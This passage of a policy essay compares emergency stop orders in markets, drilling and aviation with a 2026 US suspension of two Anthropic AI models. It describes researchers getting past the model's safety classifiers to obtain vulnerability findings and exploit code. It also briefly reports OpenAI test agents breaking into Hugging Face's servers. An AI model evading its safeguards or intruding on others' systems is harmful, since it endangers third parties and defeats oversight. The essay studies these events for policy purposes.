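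The exchange reopened nickel trading on 16 March with daily price limits, which it had never used before and many traders had not wanted. It built the software in a rush. The LME acknowledged in *Nickel Market Interim Trading Measures* (2022) that a few trades went through below the lower limit on each of the first three days, and it had to cancel those too. It also kept changing the limit, which it raised from 8% to 12% on a Friday in *Daily Price Limits Update Nickel* (2022) and to 15% the following Monday.

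The limits became permanent in 2023, and the exchange now reviews them twice a year. The LME's *Changes to Daily Price Limits for Lead and Zinc Base Metal Contracts* (2026) sets them at 12% for aluminium, copper, lead and zinc and 15% for nickel and the other metals from June 2026. Had a 15% limit applied from the start, nickel could not have risen above about $33,300 on 7 March or $38,200 on 8 March. The clearing house would have had days to collect its security, and the managers could have made decisions while awake, though traders would still have needed to buy and some would have bought elsewhere.

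### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers, and oil flowed from the well until 15 July. On 28 May the US interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells. Federal law let his department suspend operations that threatened serious harm, and he applied that power to a whole class of rigs, regardless of each rig's condition.

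Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, challenged the order, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked it. In his view, the department had not explained how one failed well showed an immediate danger at the 33 others, or why it set the threshold at 500 feet when its own safety report treated deep water as starting at 1,000. The report also gave the impression that the outside engineers who reviewed it supported the moratorium, but several said publicly that they did not.

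An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction on 8 July. Four days later Salazar issued a new order, due to last until 30 November. It covered rigs based on their type of safety equipment instead of water depth, but stopped mostly the same ones. Salazar also gave better reasons, which had been just as good in May but which the department had not written down then. Nobody had yet shown that they could contain a deepwater blowout quickly, and the ships needed to clean up a second spill were busy with the first.

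Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his injunction. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because his injunction against the first order had not forbidden the department from issuing another.

Hornbeck's victory did little to restart drilling, because Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order, and few companies would restart for only a few weeks. Even after the moratorium ended, the department did not approve a deepwater permit of the kind it had halted until late February 2011, once a company could show that it had equipment ready to contain a blowout. That condition was sensible, but operators spent much of the halt without knowing exactly what they would have to prove. The government estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium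 might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf coast.

### Trading halts at 7, 13 and 20%

US stock markets introduced preset trading halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current version compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its close on the previous trading day. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for fifteen minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen between 3.25pm and the 4pm close. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

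On Friday 13 March 2020, for example, the index closed at 2,711.02. The thresholds for Monday were therefore about 2,521, 2,359 and 2,169, and any trader could work them out over the weekend. On Sunday the Federal Reserve made an emergency rate cut. On Monday the index fell through the first threshold as the market opened, and trading stopped for fifteen minutes. It closed 12% down, just short of the second threshold.

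The 7% halt also operated on 9, 12 and 18 March. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had halted, so the halts did not stop the fall. They gave traders time to find cash, check their orders and look for buyers, and were never meant to set a floor under prices. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had apparently calmed trading without doing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. But its members had helped to run the system, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without halts.

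Exchanges and regulators took decades to settle on the thresholds. The exchanges first set them in index points, so as share prices rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997 the market closed early under the rule after a drop of only about 7%. Regulators switched to percentages the next year. The sudden crash of May 2010 did not reach the lowest threshold, then 10%, and regulators lowered the thresholds afterwards.

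### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% fall or rise in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. That day the index fell 5% soon after lunch, trading stopped, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the first halt came at 9.42am. Trading resumed at 9.57, and the market closed for the day about two minutes later. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker.

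Economists theorize that a nearby threshold for halting trading might speed up selling, which they call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it in 1994. Suppose the index is down 4.5% and trading stops at 5%. An investor who needs cash that day would normally sell in small lots until the close, to avoid pushing the price down. Because a halt may prevent her from selling later, she sells everything at once. Others who don't need cash foresee this and sell before she does. Together, their orders push the index down to the 5% threshold. When trading resumes, the next threshold is only two percentage points away, and if the index reaches it, no one can sell until the next day.

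China's circuit-breaker thresholds made both a first halt and a full closure more likely. The CSI 300 had fallen by 5% or more on several days the previous summer, so an ordinary bad day could trigger the first halt. A further fall of two percentage points would then close the market, compared with thirteen in the United States.

The events of that week fit the theory but do not prove it. Poor manufacturing figures and a weakening currency gave investors other reasons to sell. So did the coming end of an improvised measure from the 2015 crash, a six-month ban on selling by large shareholders. The ban was due to expire on 8 January, and many investors wanted to sell before it did. The index also fell about 5% on 11 January, when there was no circuit breaker. A proper test of the magnet effect would compare equally bad days with and without a threshold close by. Two days in one week are too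 few for that comparison, although the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain without some rush to sell.

### The 737 MAX as a sequence

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 under a standing power, like those of the nickel exchange and the Interior Department. Unlike a circuit breaker, this power had no numerical trigger, so officials could decide too late that an emergency existed. After the first crash, in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened before the software was ready.

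Once the agency did act, it went through five stages:

1. **Halt.** It stopped all US flights by the two models.

2. **Investigation.** On both flights, a control system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor reported that it was too high.

3. **Fix.** Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too far, and leave the pilots enough control to pull up. The FAA also required changes to wiring and cockpit alerts.

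4. **Validation.** FAA pilots flew test flights in the summer of 2020. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Europe and Brazil tried out the new pilot training with airline crews. The agency published its draft repair order for public comment.

5. **Conditional return.** In November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding, but each aircraft needed the repairs, a sensor check and a test flight before it could carry passengers, and pilots needed new simulator training. The agency itself inspected each newly built aircraft, a job it had previously delegated in part to Boeing.

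The order of these stages mattered because nobody could write the restart conditions until investigators had found the cause. So only part of the procedure was preset. The FAA had its emergency power and ordinary safety standards from the start, but worked out the list of repairs along the way. It also refused to promise a restart date, though Boeing repeatedly forecast one and eventually stopped building the aircraft for several months.

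The twenty-month grounding was very costly for Boeing and the airlines. A later case suggests that it lasted so long largely because of the type of fault. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and on 24 January it approved an inspection method that allowed each plane to fly once it passed. Checking that a panel is properly bolted on is a much smaller job than redesigning flight-control software.

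### What the cases can support

The six main cases do not divide neatly into improvised and preset:

| Measure | Fixed beforehand | Settled during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| US short-selling ban | Emergency power, thirty-day maximum | Which stocks, which exemptions |
| Nickel cancellation | Power to cancel trades in exceptional cases | When the market became disorderly, which trades to cancel |
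| Drilling moratorium | Power to suspend dangerous operations | Which rigs, for how long, what they must show to restart |
| US trading halts | Thresholds, length of halt, reopening | Nothing |
| Chinese trading halts | Thresholds, length of halt, reopening | Whether to keep the mechanism |
| 737 MAX grounding | Emergency power, safety standards | Whether an emergency existed, the list of repairs |

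The crises were too different for the American trading halts to count as a win for preset procedures and the short-selling ban as a loss for improvised ones. Markets have fallen sharply many times, and a computer can measure the fall every second, so exchanges can write a rule for it. Nobody could have written a comparable rule for an oil well that no one knew how to cap. Authorities also tend to improvise when their procedures do not fit or have already failed, as in the nickel market, so improvised measures often start from a worse position and would look bad in such a comparison even if they were perfectly chosen.

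Hurried drafting produced errors that officials had to correct in public. The SEC left out some banks, the LME's new limits let through trades they should have blocked, and Salazar's department had to write its order twice. Drafting rules in advance reduces that risk only if the thresholds are well chosen. China had months to prepare its rule but had to abandon it after four trading days. Repeated correction has contributed as much to the American thresholds as setting them early.

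The nickel case also shows that a preset control is only as reliable as the rule for switching it off. The Hong Kong staff had, in effect, an escape clause they could use without conditions or penalty. Formal theory covers this defect in detail, but a simple practical remedy is to let junior staff tighten a control on their own and require them to reach a senior colleague, even at night, before loosening it.

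Automatic triggers seem best suited to short measures that officials can easily undo. A needless fifteen-minute halt does little harm, so an exchange can accept some false alarms in return for speed. A needless grounding or moratorium can cost billions of dollars and eliminate thousands of jobs, which is a good reason to let officials decide case by case. But officials can wait too long, as they did between the two 737 MAX crashes. A middle course would be to require a decision when a risk estimate reaches a set level, but leave the choice to officials. For instance, an internal estimate of fifteen more fatal crashes could have triggered a requirement that the head of the FAA ground the fleet or explain in writing why not.

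## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

US officials had no published risk threshold when they forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models on Friday 12 June 2026. About a day after hearing that researchers had got past one model's safeguards, they used an export-control power to bar foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The public version returned on 1 July. Much of what is known about that Friday comes from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic, who disagree on important points.

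### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers can exploit them. Fable 5 went to the public and relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably reach only low-risk tasks.

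Relations with the government were already strained. That spring, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about fifty more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it then threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the telecoms company's access without any such threat.

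Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to two sources familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

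The accounts of Friday 12 June fit together only in part:

| Eastern Time | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend "hours" trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An unnamed official |
| 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| After the warning | Chief executive Dario Amodei and colleagues argue that the bypass is minor | The same Anthropic source |
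| 5.21pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10pm | Users lose access | Press reports |

A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the 1pm call on Friday was the company's first warning, but that cannot be right if officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day. The accounts of the afternoon are easier to reconcile, because the ninety minutes ran out at 2.30pm and the letter came nearly three hours later, which left time for long talks after the deadline. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and some other later accounts describe the ninety minutes as time to comply with the letter, but Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately.

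The two sides also disagree about what the government asked for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The Anthropic source described a demand to take the models down, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic eventually fixed the bypass by training a new classifier, which it could hardly have done in ninety minutes. If the deadline also applied to the fix, Anthropic could meet it only by withdrawing the models.

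The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all users.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke to Anthropic executives on Saturday, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place.

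On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, which was more heavily safeguarded, stayed offline. That order makes some sense, because officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that he could change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

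The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

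### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick acted through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The one sent to Anthropic, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

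BIS would normally have to publish a draft of a new general regulation and invite comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS can skip this step by sending an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, where secrecy and speed are useful because a public consultation would prompt buyers to rush their purchases. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters also do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive, according to S&P Global (2026).

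Commerce's authority to skip consultation here is less certain than Kessler's answer suggests. Lutnick relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technology. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for identifying such technology. They also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to restore access.

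The larger legal dispute is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably qualify. But Fable 5's users only send requests and receive answers, and the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it decided in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

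Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away its technology, because users can train a rival model on a large number of its answers. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests another possible reply, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, regardless of what users asked.

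The order was also too broad. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but barred foreign nationals everywhere from using the models without a licence. This requirement covered Canadian accountants asking Fable 5 about depreciation as well as Russian intelligence officers.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he wrote before the letter became public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay examined the provisions Lutnick cited and found his legal backing "novel and uncertain". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". These assessments suggest a substantial chance that Commerce would have lost in court, at least over remote users.

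One customer, the litigation software start-up Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before claiming so large a power. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide. However, the department claims that it can reimpose them, which gives Legion a reason to continue.

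### What the June executive order allowed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability within sixty days and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

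The order added that nothing in this section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This prevents agencies from citing the section as a source of licensing power, but a later clause preserves whatever powers they already have under other laws. The executive order therefore neither authorised Lutnick's letter nor prohibited it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reads the wording more broadly, as an explicit bar on mandatory licensing and preclearance, and concludes that Lutnick imposed what the president had disclaimed. Its argument is stronger as a point about policy, because a company reading the order on 9 June would not have expected to need a licence on 12 June.

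Administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. It is hard to see how the company could have honored the order by following the framework, which was voluntary and not due until August. Anthropic had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before release. The company says it received explicit approval to deploy the model, whereas a source close to it told Axios only that officials had known of the release and not objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the difference matters because officials who raise no objection have not necessarily judged a product safe.

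### The government's case

Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos-class models had hacking skills too dangerous for general release. By the company's own reasoning, only the safeguards made a public version acceptable, so a report that someone had bypassed them was alarming. The report came from a major investor with an interest in Anthropic's success. Sacks called the investor a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides and said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

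According to officials, the government tried persuasion first. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In the letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

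Officials may have feared that this was already happening. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks. No evidence for the suspicion has become public.

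Kessler defended the decision before the House committee, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He did not describe what CAISI had found before the letter went out, and CAISI would have had about a day to study Amazon's report.

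### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter did not specify the danger. According to the statement, the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic also argued that every developer's models have narrow bypasses, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

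The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 30 June, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one example of exploit code. Its 12 June statement had not mentioned that code. The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they did think this of the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown would be weaker, but Anthropic is the only source for their opinion.

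Even if the comparisons are right, they show only that what Amazon's researchers obtained was commonplace. Officials were worried about what a skilled attacker might obtain from a much more capable model with the same technique. Trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do would test this. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5 but has not described such a test. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, which is a reason to worry about the model but is little evidence of what the bypass can expose.

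Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Neither her opinion nor their request is a substitute for independent testing. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

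Some critics suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon was already trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. Two weeks later the government also restricted a rival's model, which suggests that its concern extended beyond a company it disliked.

### A stop order that changed the rules

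Lutnick's letter was formally a stop order, since it named one company and two products and left other developers' legal duties unchanged. It was also improvised, because officials used a power over exports to withdraw an online service. But other developers had good reason to treat it as a rule change. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the government first. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

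OpenAI's next release followed that pattern. On 26 June the company complied with a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, and delayed the full public launch. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The June executive order already envisaged early access for selected partners, so the letter to Anthropic may not have caused the delay, but the letter did make such a request harder to refuse. When a House member asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

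Viewed as a rule change, the episode had most of the faults that make late rule changes objectionable. Developers learned of the rule from anonymous remarks, and had no text, no stated threshold and no chance to comment. A stop order can avoid these problems. The FAA published its reasons for grounding the 737 MAX, so other manufacturers could see what had prompted it. Commerce could have published a short statement that the order applied only to Anthropic and that general standards would follow in August.

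The letter also lacked a restart condition, since it explained how to apply for a licence but not the criteria for granting one. Commerce had less excuse for this than the FAA in 2019, because it already knew which technique Amazon had used and could have made blocking that technique the condition from the first day. According to press accounts, officials instead demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build.

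### The costs on each side

| Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Of acting** | |
| All users lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks | Documented |
| Automated work froze mid-task, and companies switched to rivals, some of them Chinese | Axios reported it, without figures |
| Security teams lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks | Documented, but not the effect on their defences |
| Legion's business suffered | Legion's claim in court |
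| The new classifier blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic acknowledges it, without giving a rate |
| Allies turn away from American AI | Politicians in Britain and France called for it |
| **Feared from waiting** | |
| Attackers use Fable 5 against computer systems | No public evidence of an attack |
| Foreign military intelligence uses the models | Lutnick stated the risk; no public evidence that it happened |
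| A China-linked group already had access | One anonymous source |

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned of a further cost if the restrictions were not temporary, calling them "not great news for U.S. tech firms" in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The restrictions were lifted within weeks, and no one has published an estimate of the total losses.

Nearly all the documented harms came from acting, but that does not prove the government wrong, because users notice a missing model within minutes, whereas nobody can observe an attack that the shutdown prevented. The better criticism is that officials could have shared their evidence without helping any attacker, either by briefing the relevant congressional committees in secret or by asking CAISI for a written finding within days.

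Officials might also have found a less disruptive measure. Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the problem, with a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow bypass and an emergency order only for an acute threat. A patch and monitoring would have suited this case if Anthropic was right that the bypass was narrow. If officials really could not tell on Friday how far the bypass reached, a halt of a few days while CAISI checked would have been easier to defend than one with no end date.

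The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that emergency orders against widely used models require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and expire after thirty days unless renewed with new evidence. This suspension lasted eighteen days, so the time limit would not have shortened it. The required finding would have mattered more, because on the public evidence officials could not have shown ongoing harm on 12 June. Under the proposal, the order would have been unlawful even if Amazon had found something far worse that nobody had yet exploited.

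## When an AI regulator should hold off from changing the rules

The June letter to Anthropic was a stop order that other developers treated as a rule change. A regulator that wants to keep the two apart has to decide when a change to the general rules should wait. The case for waiting rests on five premises:

1. Late changes upset reliance.
2. Early evidence is poor, so a rule written during an incident may aim at the wrong fault.
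3. Fear distorts judgment, and people overrate a danger that has just made the news.
4. Crisis measures outlast the crisis.
5. Firms and officials exploit urgency to get measures they wanted anyway.

### Reliance and early evidence

Reliance on existing rules is a weaker reason for waiting in AI than in elections. County officials print ballots for one fixed day, and a late change can waste the whole print run. A developer that releases a new model every few months is already revising its plans, so it can often add a new test to the next release. Its customers are less flexible, because a hospital that has rebuilt its drug ordering around one AI agent cannot replace it in ten days. The reliance argument also requires an existing rule. If the law has never covered an activity, such as a laboratory's internal tests, a company may have hoped to stay unregulated, but it had no promise to rely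 on.

The claim about early evidence has better support. Most major US financial laws followed a crisis, according to Yale law professor Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. Legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they use proposals that advocates drafted earlier for other problems. One of Romano's examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. The act made companies pay an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. Congress took that requirement from a 1991 banking law, and Romano says nobody analysed whether it suited public companies of every size and type.

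AI legislators have had similar trouble even without a crisis. Leicht describes in *A Moving Target* how the drafters of the European Union's AI Act began with rules for finished systems, then added rules for general-purpose models based partly on how much computing was used to train them. Developers then began improving results by using more computing when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not measure. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object to the training thresholds in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act because a threshold meant to cover a few giant models will eventually cover ordinary ones.

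But waiting helps only if better evidence arrives, and one of Romano's own comparisons suggests it may not. The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Central bankers and bank supervisors worked on the second accord from 1998 to 2004, with far more expertise than Congress and little media pressure. Romano thinks they did no better than Congress. The accords encouraged banks everywhere to hold mortgage assets, which then collapsed together. Romano blames political bargaining and markets that change faster than anyone can study them. If six fairly calm years did not produce a sound rule, haste only partly explains why rules fail. An AI regulator that waits for full understanding may never get it.

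### Fear

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it, and comic books, video games and chatbots caused alarm in turn. These examples don't show how often fear misleads people, because they leave out the warnings that proved right.

Early steam trains are a more useful example. As Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the real danger, exploding boilers. The authorities' mistake is a reason to doubt the first rule anyone proposes, but it doesn't justify letting a train run with a leaking boiler.

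Fear also leads to more bills than laws. Dickinson cites a tracker listing over 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, yet Perez found in October 2026 that Congress had created no federal regime for stopping AI systems. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. This does not prove that officials are too timid, since many of those harms may have been over before anyone could act, or too small to justify a halt, but it does make habitual overreaction seem less likely.

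### Laws that stay

Crisis laws tend to last. Romano notes that Congress took decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial from investment banking. It took eleven years to make modest changes to an anti-bribery law, and eight to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule. Repeal normally needs both chambers and the president, so opponents have several chances to block it. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" that works as a one-way ratchet. Not everyone accepts this view, which *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) attributes to "one prominent group of scholars".

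A law's durability is a problem only if the law is bad. The 1933 act that separated commercial and investment banking also created federal deposit insurance, which few Americans want to abolish. Romano also chose statutes she considers largely misguided, so we cannot infer from them how crisis laws turn out on average.

The premise that rules become permanent also applies much better to statutes than to orders. The short-selling ban, the controls on Anthropic's models and the 737 MAX grounding all ended within two years without needing a vote in Congress. Fear of permanence is therefore a good reason to delay a statute, but a much weaker reason to delay an order.

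Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that legislators can pass an AI rule and amend it as they learn, and that doing nothing is also a decision. But the two professors concede that agreement is hard to reach and that institutions favour stability, so rules often stay in place despite evidence against them. Their reply therefore depends on something forcing legislators to review the rules.

Romano proposes a sunset after five or six years. The law would state how to judge its success, a panel of outside experts would review it, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's advice. Dickinson and Frazier would add a sunrise clause, which keeps a rule from taking effect until certain conditions are met, such as the agency having the staff to enforce it.

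John Coffee, another law professor, objects that the public pays attention to finance only in a crisis, so a later review would let industry lobbyists control the law. Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in quiet years too, and that lobbyists find it harder to control a public vote than an agency's technical revisions. Her answer assumes that both sides have organised groups, which may not yet be true in a young industry. The evidence for sunsets is modest. Thirty-five US states adopted them for government agencies in the late 1970s, and the few studies are favourable but mostly qualitative. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money. Five years would also be far too long for AI, where a rule about model testing could be out of date within one.

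### Who gains from hurry and who gains from delay

Legislators can use urgency to take credit while passing on the blame. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, required agencies to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. A year later, the agencies had missed 104 deadlines for rules. Romano suspects that this kind of delegation suits legislators, who can claim to have acted and then blame the agency if a rule goes wrong.

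Large companies can gain as well, because they can afford to comply with rules that drive out their rivals. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson expects the same in AI, and expects the biggest developers to help shape the rules meant to restrain them.

But delay is as easy to exploit as urgency. States defending unlawful election maps benefit when a case drags on, and a developer expecting an expensive rule benefits from each month the regulator spends on further study. Regulators should therefore be as wary of companies that ask for more time as they are of politicians who say there is no time to wait.

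### Where the comparison with elections fails

A judge who declines to change election rules in October knows that the reason for waiting will be gone after the November election. An AI regulator waiting to learn the cause of an incident can't know how long the wait will last, because investigators may find the cause in four days or never.

Harm may also grow while the regulator waits. An unlawful voting rule does most of its damage during one voting period, and nobody can copy it overnight. By contrast, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents were using that method within hours, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

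A freeze could also become permanent, because developers keep releasing models. If four companies each released a major model every three months, on evenly staggered dates, there would be a release about every twenty-three days. A ban on changing the rules in the thirty days before a major release would then never lapse. Leicht thinks it is too early for comprehensive AI law, yet he opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because he thought AI might call for urgent action at any point. The US Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

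### A model of acting or waiting

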